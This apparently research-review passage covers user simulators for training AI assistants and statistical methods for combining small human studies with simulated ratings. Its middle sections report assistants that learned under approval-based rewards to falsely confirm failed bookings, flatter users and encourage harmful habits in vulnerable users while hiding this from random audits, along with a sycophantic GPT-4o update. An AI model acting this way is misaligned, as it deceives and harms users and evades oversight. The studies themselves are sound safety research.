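Model size mattered more for fine-tuned simulators than for prompted ones. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. When the prompted simulator with personality traits ran on newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the figures were 60.0% and 63.3%. The assistant trained with the larger of these two prompted simulators beat the one trained with the smaller in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so Suh and colleagues' conclusion that larger prompted simulators bring no significant gain is slightly too strong. The gain is still small, and even the smallest fine-tuned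 simulator led to a higher win rate over the untrained assistant than the largest prompted one. All these size comparisons used only WildBench.

### A gain that people did not share

On WildBench, training on the plain prompted simulator appeared to produce a small but real improvement, with a win rate of 55.4% (52.7–58.1%), whereas the win rate in human evaluation was 50.6%.

The benchmark also overstated the benefit of the fine-tuned simulator, with a win rate of 68.4% compared with 58.1% when people chose. People's choices may simply be noisier, which would pull every win rate towards 50%. If that shrank both leads in the same proportion, the 5.4-point lead on WildBench would become about 2.4 points with people, and 52.4% is well inside the confidence interval for their choices. The data are therefore consistent with either a small gain or none. The tasks also differed, since people did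 only writing tasks while WildBench also covers coding and mathematics. Still, a developer relying only on the benchmark would have expected more from either kind of training than people noticed.

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained on. One of these was a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later conversations with different ChatGPT models, which no assistant had met in training. The table gives the judges' average scores, rescaled to 100:

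| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on plain prompted simulator | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants score equally well with the plain prompted simulator, but nearly ten points apart with the fine-tuned ones. A developer who tested an assistant only with the simulator that had trained it would miss this difference. In a similar comparison, the gap between assistants trained on the fine-tuned simulator and those trained on the simulator with real openings widened as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer.

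Suh and colleagues suggest testing assistants on simulators they weren't trained with, as a cheap substitute for testing with people. This test ranked the two trained assistants correctly. But it also scored the assistant trained on the plain prompted simulator 12 points above the untrained one, while people saw no difference between those two.

The paper attributes that assistant's failure with people to the simulator's unrealistic messages. A wrong reward probably contributed too, because this test used the same kind of score that the assistant had learned to raise. An assistant that has learned to please the judges will keep doing so with any simulator, so changing the simulator can't reveal the habit.

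### Prompted simulators that seem to have helped

An earlier study reached a more favourable result with a prompted simulator. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted assistants to ask about unclear requests instead of guessing. A judge that scores one reply at a time tends to discourage this, because a question solves nothing by itself. Their program therefore takes each possible reply, has GPT-4o-mini play the user for the next few turns, and scores the conversation that results:

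reward = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

The task score compares the final result with a known answer, such as the original of an article that the simulated user wants written. The length term is the amount of text, weighted by λ, and a language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The program averages the reward over several simulated continuations. In one example, the user wants code that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrongly assumes that it should also remove punctuation and common words. The trained assistant asks first, which earns little immediate reward but leads to correct code.

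Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the untrained model (Llama 3.1 8B), the untrained model with an instruction to ask questions, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untrained one, and people finished 10.4% sooner. People took about 6% longer with the instructed model than with the untrained model alone, and one person complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Training therefore seems to have taught the assistant something about when a question is worth asking.

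Both studies used the same three kinds of writing, but their rewards differed, so this result may not contradict that of Suh and colleagues. Wu and colleagues penalised length and included a comparison with a known answer, which is harder to satisfy with polish alone. Asking a useful question is also a fairly general skill. It helps with any user who knows something the assistant doesn't, so the simulator may not have to be very realistic to teach it.

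The human tests also differed. Wu and colleagues asked people about a whole conversation with one assistant. In the side-by-side test, the conversation continued from whichever reply the person chose, so both assistants worked from the same history. If one asked a good question, the other could use the answer on the next turn. That test is sensitive to the quality of single replies but could easily miss the benefit of a better strategy. Wu and colleagues also did not vary the simulator, so a fine-tuned one might have helped people even more.

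In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models in five interactive environments, including travel planning and customer service, and tested them in these and three others. During training, another language model, Qwen3-32B, played the user. The rewards came mostly from fixed rules. In travel planning, for example, the model received a reward of 0.2 for asking about a relevant preference, 1 for recommending the best option and 0.8 for an acceptable one. When GPT-4o played the user in the test, the best trained model averaged 0.57 across the eight environments, while GPT-4o averaged 0.44 as the assistant.

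Qian and colleagues also tested two of the trained models with real people. In a game where the model guesses what the user is thinking of, the larger model was right in 56% of games with the simulated user and 78% with people. The researchers attribute the improvement to people treating the game as a joint effort and giving hints, whereas GPT-4o, the simulated user, mostly answered yes, no or maybe.

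This is weak evidence that the training helped anyone. The participants were five computer science PhD students who played only two guessing games and never played with an untrained model. An untrained model might have benefited from their hints just as much. The result shows that simulated users can be harder to work with than real ones, at least in a game where the simulator follows its instructions more strictly than people do.

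### Newer methods that people have not tested

Three papers from October 2026 propose better simulators or better ways to train on them, but none tested the trained assistants with people.

Phan and colleagues trained agents in the environments from *UserRL*, using either GPT-5.5 or their own simulator, MIMESIS-9B, as the user. They then tested the agents with nine other simulators. Training with MIMESIS-9B led to higher scores with all nine, averaging 29.5, compared with 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5.

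Another method raised the average to 31.1. Before each message, MIMESIS-9B writes a private thought, such as what the agent's last reply lacked. After the conversation, a coaching model turns this thought and the user's reaction into a short note on how the agent could have done better. The program then checks which words of the agent's original reply become more likely when the agent has the note, and reinforces those words most strongly. The agent doesn't have the thoughts or notes when it is in use, so it has to learn to anticipate them.

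The agreement among the nine simulators is less convincing than it sounds because they all tested the same agents. If one training run had gone better than the other by chance, every simulator would probably have shown a gain. The simulators may also share habits that people lack. Repeating the training several times would easily address the first problem, but addressing the second requires human participants.

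*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* dispenses with the separate judge. Before each message, its simulator privately rates the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average rating over the conversation. The table shows what this did for a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on WildBench:

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
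|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.3 |
| Prompted | Simulator's own rating | 40.5% | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned, without ratings | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | Simulator's own rating | 41.4% | 2.5 |

The saving in computation is large, and the simulator's ratings trained the assistant about as well as the judge did. The other differences are small. With a separate judge, replacing the prompted simulator with an ordinary fine-tuned one gained only 0.8 points. For Suh and colleagues, the same change gained 4.9 points, with real opening messages in both cases. The simulators here were much smaller, at 4 billion parameters, which may explain some of the difference, but the advantage of fine-tuning evidently depends on the set-up.

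The evaluation is also partly circular, because Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the ratings used to train the simulator and judged the final test. An assistant that had learned to give responses that Gemini rates highly would do well with both the simulator and the final test. The simulator's ratings do correlate somewhat with people's, at 0.38 on the SimulatorArena conversations, compared with 0.24 for a prompted simulator of the same size. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* did not include a human evaluation of whether the trained assistants were better.

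The third paper, *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), studies users who leave things out. The researchers had a cooperative simulator write each reply, then deleted some sentences at random before the agent saw it. This reduces the information the agent receives without changing the user's goal or knowledge. On booking tasks, an agent trained with complete replies succeeded 85.5% of the time, but this fell to 74.6% when 40% of sentences were deleted.

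An agent trained on replies with missing sentences reached only 74.8% under the same conditions. On shop tasks it did slightly worse than the agent trained on complete replies (39.2% against 41.2%). Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask for information five times as often after a deletion, but success on the booking tasks changed by less than two points.

Bao and colleagues trace part of the problem to GRPO giving every turn in a conversation the same credit. In their alternative, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The program then compares turns from different conversations where these notes describe the same situation, so asking for a missing date can get more credit than repeating a failed search. With 40% of sentences missing, this raised success on the booking tasks from 72.0% to 76.8% for a smaller model and from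 74.8% to 81.5% for a larger one.

These gains need to be replicated, because three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points. The final test again used only simulated users, which leave out details differently from real customers. Sentences missing from the simulator's messages remain in its own record of the conversation, so nothing prompts it to mention those details again. A real customer may leave out a detail without knowing that it matters.

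### Why training can spoil a good score

All these methods train on a proxy, a score that stands in for what people want. Even if the proxy ranks existing assistants exactly as people do, it may be a poor training target.

Suppose that an assistant's true value to people is its helpfulness minus its flattery, but the judge mistakenly adds flattery instead of subtracting it:

| Assistant | Helpfulness | Flattery | True value | Judge's score |
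|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C after training | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The judge ranks A, B and C perfectly because they flatter equally, so its mistake of rewarding flattery doesn't affect their order. Training then reinforces any change that raises the score. Flattery is easier to increase than helpfulness, so the trained assistant gets the highest score despite being the worst of the four. The developer could not have predicted this from any rank correlation computed on A, B and C.

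This is called reward over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which raising the proxy lowers the true reward. It is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it their target. The hypothetical search system that returned only what its judge accepted is one example, and reinforcement learning is an efficient way of finding such systems. A real example is UserLM-2.0, which learned to evade a fixed detector of artificial text.

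*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how the problem develops during training. To avoid paying for repeated human ratings, the experiment used a fixed scoring model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. According to the later paper's summary, as training against a proxy continued, the true score at first rose roughly with √*K* and then fell, where *K* measures how far the trained model's output has moved from the original model's. During the rise, each further gain therefore required a larger change in output than the last. A developer who trains on a proxy sees only the proxy's score, which can keep rising after the true score has started to fall.

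A moderate amount of training on an imperfect reward can therefore still help, and the improvement with the fine-tuned simulator may be an example. But the training curve can't show when to stop. Scores from judges that weren't used in training provide some warning, unless those judges make the same mistakes as the training judge.

The assistant can exploit flaws in the simulator as well as in the judge. Suh and colleagues warn that, as an assistant changes, it may steer conversations into situations missing from the simulator's training data, where the simulated user behaves unreliably. They suggest starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. But a short simulation can't reward a strategy that only helps later in the conversation.

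### When users reward the wrong thing

A better simulator would reduce some of these errors. It would not help if real users themselves reward something harmful.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a small assistant, Llama 3 8B, trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asks for a flight or other booking, but the assistant's booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant admits it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the user from travelling at all.

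A real traveller would probably also give a thumbs-up to a false confirmation if asked before check-in. The simulated user's reaction is realistic, and the reward measures it correctly. The mistake is using the user's immediate approval as the training goal.

In other settings, the assistant learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage harmful habits. Williams and colleagues then had most simulated users who discussed personal problems rate such encouragement badly, while a few still rewarded it. Even when those few were 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else, so checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the harmful replies. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

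The remedies were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety training improved scores on safety tests more than it reduced the harmful behaviour. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the assistant sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

These experiments show what training does when some users reward harm, but not how many real users do. The researchers designed the vulnerable simulated users to reward harm and gave them background descriptions implying that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant. Real people rarely supply such clear clues. In another setting, simulated users who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

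A milder version of this happened with real users a few months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

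Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

The ratings may not have been the only cause of the problem, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The case is still strong evidence against relying on user approval. The users were real, so a flawed simulator can't explain why both their ratings and the A/B tests were misleading.

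User satisfaction is a flawed training target even when a developer can measure it perfectly, because people can rate only what they notice at the time. A perfect simulator would reproduce their ratings, including their mistakes.

When an outcome can be checked, a developer can make the reward depend on it. If the program looks for the booking in the database, a false confirmation earns no reward. But no database can show whether advice about a marriage or a career was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the case, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it is hard to simulate. Conversation logs seldom record how people felt about the advice a month later, so a simulator trained on them has little to learn from.

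## Combining a small human study with many simulated judgements

A developer who compares a simulator with people has to collect human data, and can use that data for more than deciding whether the simulator passes. Developers usually make the comparison once and, if the results look similar, rely on the simulator from then on. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that this practice cannot rule out systematic bias. In the largest study they cite, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A simulator with similar error rates would detect most real improvements to an assistant, but would also report many improvements that did not exist.

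Labels that are accurate on most individual cases can still produce misleading results when they are analysed together. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis that used them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the labelling errors are related to what the researcher is studying. Instead of relying on the simulator alone, researchers can keep some people in every study and use their judgements to measure its error.

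### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known way to do this comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose a company wants to know how satisfied its customers are with an assistant, on a scale of 1 to 5. It asks 200 randomly chosen customers to rate their conversations. An LLM judge rates the same 200 conversations and 10,000 others. The estimate is the judge's average over the large set, plus the average difference between human and judge on the small one:

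estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f*)

Here *y* is a human rating and *f* is a simulated one. The first sum runs over the *N* cases that only the judge rated, and the second over the *n* cases that both the judge and customers rated. If the judge averages 4.1 on the large set and 4.2 on the small one, where customers average 3.6, the estimate is 4.1 − (4.2 − 3.6) = 3.5.

The judge doesn't have to be accurate. If it added another whole point to every rating, the first average would rise by 1, the correction would fall by 1, and the estimate would still be 3.5. What matters is how much its error varies from case to case:

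variance = Var(*y* − *f*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. With thousands of simulated ratings, the second term is close to zero, so the interval's width depends almost entirely on the first.

Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that, when used to estimate an average, this method is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. They extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method separately and found that its intervals were valid, whereas those from an earlier correction method were valid only under very strong assumptions.

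Prediction-powered inference requires that the cases people rate come from the same population as the rest and were not used to train or tune the judge. Both conditions are easy to break. If mostly contented customers answer the survey, for example, the method will give a precise estimate that overstates satisfaction among customers as a whole.

### The tuned version and effective sample size

If the simulated ratings have little to do with the human ones, subtracting them adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight λ, which sets how much the simulator counts:

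estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the large set − simulated average on the small set)

λ = Cov(*y*, *f*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*f*))

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the simulator. If human and simulated ratings are equally spread out and the number of simulated ratings is unlimited, the best λ equals the correlation between them, ρ. With a correlation of 0.7, the estimate in the example is 3.6 + 0.7 × (4.1 − 4.2) = 3.53. Judging by the simulated ratings, the 200 sampled conversations went slightly better than average, so the formula lowers the human average a little.

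The gain is easiest to express as an effective sample size, the number of human ratings that would give an equally precise estimate without a simulator. Under the same assumptions it is *n* / (1 − ρ²) for the tuned version and *n* / (2 × (1 − ρ)) for the untuned one. For 200 human ratings:

| Correlation | Tuned | Untuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 333 |
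| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the untuned version is worse than ignoring the simulator by the equivalent of 57 human ratings. At 0.5, the two are equally good. In theory, the tuned version is never worse than ignoring the simulator, but this is guaranteed only for large samples, because the developer has to estimate λ from the same few human ratings. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026), which applies the idea to predicting A/B tests, gives the same caveat.

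At a correlation of 0.7, even unlimited simulated ratings improve precision slightly less than doubling the human sample would. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 200 customers alone give a margin of error of 0.14 points, and adding the judge's ratings reduces it to 0.10. To reduce it much further, the company needs more customers or a judge whose ratings correlate more closely with theirs.

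### The correlation has to be case by case

The ρ in these formulas is the correlation between the human and the simulated score for the same case. Published correlations are often for averages instead, like the 0.77 that Dou and colleagues reported for their best tutoring simulator, which reached only 0.36 on single conversations. A developer who put 0.77 into the formula would expect 200 human ratings to be worth 491, when they would really be worth about 230. (These are rank correlations, so the figures are approximate.)

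Even a correlation of 0.36 is too optimistic, because that simulator's profiles came from the human conversations, and no such profile exists for a case that no person has done. The plain simulator's 0.27 is a fairer guide, and would make 200 human ratings as informative as 216. The correlation of 0.38 in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* would raise that to 234, but those simulators rated real conversations, which are available only if people have already used the assistant.

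Gains in real studies are about this size. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, raising the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula for an average, that implies a correlation of about 0.35. Another study, with 100 human responses, gained at most 14%. Better models may help, but no simulator can predict how a person's answer to the same question will vary from day to day.

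Whether a small gain is worthwhile depends on prices. Dou and colleagues paid about $11 per human conversation and 10 cents per simulated one. At those prices, adding 2,000 simulated cases to a study of 200 human ones, and simulating those 200 as well, would cost $220. At a correlation of 0.36, this would save about 27 human conversations, which would have cost roughly $290. At 0.7, it would save 161, which would have cost about $1,770. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the bias would be just as happy using that data alone, and at the lower correlation many probably would.

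### Comparing two systems

Most developers want to know which of two assistants is better. They can compare the assistants' corrected averages, but they need a separate human sample for each assistant. Suppose a simulator gives assistant A an average of 4.3, which is 0.5 points too high, and assistant B an average of 4.1, which is 0.2 too high. The corrected averages are 3.8 and 3.9, so B is ahead. Subtracting a pooled correction of 0.35 from both would wrongly leave A ahead. None of the four sets of existing checks that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tried detected this kind of bias, but correcting each assistant's average separately removes it.

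If the same people use both assistants on matched tasks, the developer can apply the formula to the differences between the two ratings. The relevant correlation is then between the human and simulated differences. It may be much lower than the correlation between the human and simulated ratings, because a simulator can predict that a task is annoying without predicting which assistant handles it better.

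A simulated experiment can also go wrong in a way that a real one can't. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that two simulated users who start with the same description can drift into different people as they respond to different assistants. In a test of two health coaches, one copy of a 30-year-old man might become keener on exercise than the other, so the experiment would partly compare two kinds of user. Researchers can remedy this by specifying more of the user's characteristics at the start. They can detect it by asking the simulated users about something the assistant could not have changed, such as their habits before the conversation. If the answers differ between the two assistants, the users differ too.

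### Confidence intervals for search metrics

In search evaluation, the cases are queries. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, FLAN-UL2, to label the results for every query in two TREC collections, and human labels for only some. The model's labels were far too generous. On one collection, they gave the standard BM25 formula a DCG@10 of 12.93, compared with 8.25 from human labels.

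They applied the untuned formula, with DCG from human labels as *y* and DCG from the model's labels as *f*. Intervals from human labels alone needed about 40 labelled queries on one collection and more than 100 on the other to contain the true value 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference needed fewer than 20 and fewer than 40, but its intervals were wider than the human-only ones on the first collection and about as wide on the second. A weak correlation between *y* and *f* could explain this, and the tuned version might have avoided it, though the human-only intervals were also too narrow for small samples.

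Their second method shifts the model's predicted grades up to get an optimistic score and down to get a pessimistic one. It then uses the human-labelled queries to find how large the shifts must be for the range between the two scores to contain the true score often enough. This method gave the narrowest intervals, needed fewer than 30 and 50 labelled queries, and can also give a range for a single query.

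Precision at *k* is harder to correct because people label individual documents, while the metric is calculated for each query. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* solves this by reformulating the calculation, and evaluates the new version on a public benchmark and a live A/B test.

An older correction uses the judge's error rates. If a judge accepts 80% of relevant results and 30% of irrelevant ones, a developer subtracts 0.3 from the measured precision and divides by 0.5, the difference between the two rates. A measured 0.65 then becomes the true 0.70. But the correction fails if the judge is more lenient with one system. If that system measures 0.70 when its true precision is 0.50, the correction gives 0.80. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with the prediction-powered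 one and derives the conditions under which the prediction-powered one has the smaller variance.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

An evaluator who wants to stop hiring annotators needs a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a procedure that leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees more with the remaining annotators.

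Suppose three assessors label 100 documents, and the evaluator compares both the model and the first assessor with the other two. The model matches them at least as well as she does on 80 documents, and she matches them at least as well as the model does on 85, with ties counting for both. Her lead is five percentage points. The evaluator has chosen a margin, ε, for how much worse the model may be in return for its lower cost. If ε is 20 points, a significance test shows that her lead is smaller than ε, so the model "wins" against her. A model passes if it wins against at least half of the assessors. With fewer than 30 items, the test needs a statistical method that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

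The procedure requires the same annotators to label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by testing whether the members of a panel that mixes people and the model agree with each other nearly as well as the members of an all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough. Both tests compare the model with whichever people took part. If those people barely agree with each other, a model can pass even if its labels mean little, so *AltRA-Test* recommends reporting human agreement alongside the result. *AltRA-Test* also cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators.

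These tests suit relevance labels better than satisfaction, because several assessors can label one document but only one person had the conversation. Passing also doesn't remove the need for correction, because a judge that scores every item slightly too high can do better than most annotators and still inflate an average over 10,000 conversations.

### How many people a simulator is worth

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, studied a different way of combining the two sources. Their simulators predicted what share of a population would choose each answer to a survey question. A simulator is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of *r* random people. The researcher then treats its prediction as *r* extra answers:

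estimate = (*n* × human result + *r* × simulated result) / (*n* + *r*)

On 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen simulators were each worth between 6 and 23 respondents. The best one would therefore double the effective size of a poll of about 20 people but add almost nothing to a poll of 2,000. Unlike prediction-powered inference, this formula keeps part of the simulator's bias. If the best simulator is 15 points off on a question, it moves the estimate from 20 people by 8 points and the estimate from 200 people by 1.5. Such misses are a real risk, since the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best simulator's squared error.

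Adding more simulators hardly helped. All sixteen together were worth 25 respondents, because they mostly made the same mistakes. When the best simulator was wrong by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Adding real survey results to the prompt helped much more. On newer polls, the best simulator alone was worth 31 respondents, and twelve extra simulators raised that only to 33. Giving it the real results of three other questions from the same survey instead raised it to 38.5, and giving it the results of half the survey raised it to 50.5.

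Predicting opinion polls is a different task from playing a customer, so the numbers may not apply to simulated customers. But developers have the same choice between paying for another simulator and giving the current one some human results, and giving it human results looks more promising. If they do, they can't also use the results they put in the prompt to test the simulator.

### Choosing people, tasks and simulators

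The developer should first write down the claim, including the outcome, systems, users and largest tolerable error. They then need two separate sets of human data, one for improving the simulator and one for testing and correcting it. Zhou and colleagues suggest using different people and different tasks for each set. To keep the two sets separate, they did not use any of their own 451 conversations for training.

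People can repeat just a subset of the simulated tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend one that covers each domain and includes easy and hard tasks. Seshadri and colleagues gave each participant two harder tasks and two easier ones, in random order. A sample like this contains more hard tasks than real use does, so the developer should compute the correction separately for each difficulty level and weight it by how common that level is in real use. If a simulator overstates success by 5 points on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones, and 80% of real tasks are easy, the correction is 8 points. An unweighted average would give 12.5.

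Every group of users that the claim covers needs its own human sample, because simulators are better calibrated for some groups than for others. Corrections estimated from other groups help, but leave much of the error in place. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured the average error of six simulators on survey questions in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for five other countries. The typical error in those five countries fell from 19.4 points to 12.9.

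Groups also have to be big enough. With 40 people doing four tasks each, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 8 points if the 160 conversations are independent, and 15 if each person's four conversations always end the same way. The real margin will be in between, so the analysis has to account for repeated conversations by the same person.

Using several simulators shows whether a result depends on the choice of simulator. If they disagree about which assistant is better, the developer knows to ask people. Agreement is weaker evidence, because 58% of the error variance in Zerhoudi's study was common to all six simulators. Disagreement helps show what people should check first, but it is not enough by itself. When Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of country comparisons with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the clear verdicts on the rest were still wrong, down from 63.7%.

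A correction applies only to the system, simulator and users it was measured on. A new version of the assistant leads to different conversations, a new model behind the simulator makes different errors, and a launch in another country brings different customers. Each change requires new human data. A company with a live product can ask a small random sample of customers for ratings every week and check whether the gap between those and the simulated ratings has changed.

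### What to report and when to stop

A reader should be able to see how much of the result comes from people. A report therefore needs:

- the number of people and of human and simulated cases, and how the developer recruited the people and chose the tasks
- the simulator's model, version and prompt, and which human data went into improving it
- the human average, the raw simulated average and the corrected average, with confidence intervals
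- the case-by-case correlation and the effective sample size
- the same results for each user group and difficulty level
- whether the ranking of systems is the same with people as with each simulator

Zerhoudi's study offers a usable rule for deciding when to stop collecting human data. The researcher fixes a margin of acceptable error in advance and computes a 95% confidence interval for the simulator's error. If the whole interval is within the margin, the data support the simulator. If the whole interval is outside, they contradict it. Otherwise the question is unresolved. With a margin of five points, an error of 12 ± 6 contradicts the simulator, and an error of 2 ± 6 is unresolved. An unresolved result is a reason to collect more human data or make a weaker claim, and should not be counted as support for the simulator.

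Certifying a simulator takes more data than most studies have. Suppose human and simulated users disagree on whether the task succeeded in 36% of cases. Even if the disagreements cancel out exactly, the developer needs about 550 paired cases before the confidence interval for the difference in success rates fits within five percentage points of zero. Correcting the simulator takes fewer people, which is a good argument for doing that instead.

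*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers use simulated estimates only after the model has passed checks against human data. It doesn't recommend using them for safety-critical claims without independent human validation.

If human judgements contradict the simulated scores on a claim, developers should stop using uncorrected simulated scores for that claim. If the contradiction appears in only one user group, this applies only to claims about that group. For example, if people clearly prefer one assistant and the simulated scores favour the other, the developer should stop using the simulator to choose between them. The same applies if the simulated users of the two assistants differ in ways the assistants could not have caused. A biased simulator can still be used in prediction-powered inference,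 because the human sample corrects the bias. Developers should stop using it there if its scores correlate so weakly with human judgements that the simulated cases cost more than the human cases they save.
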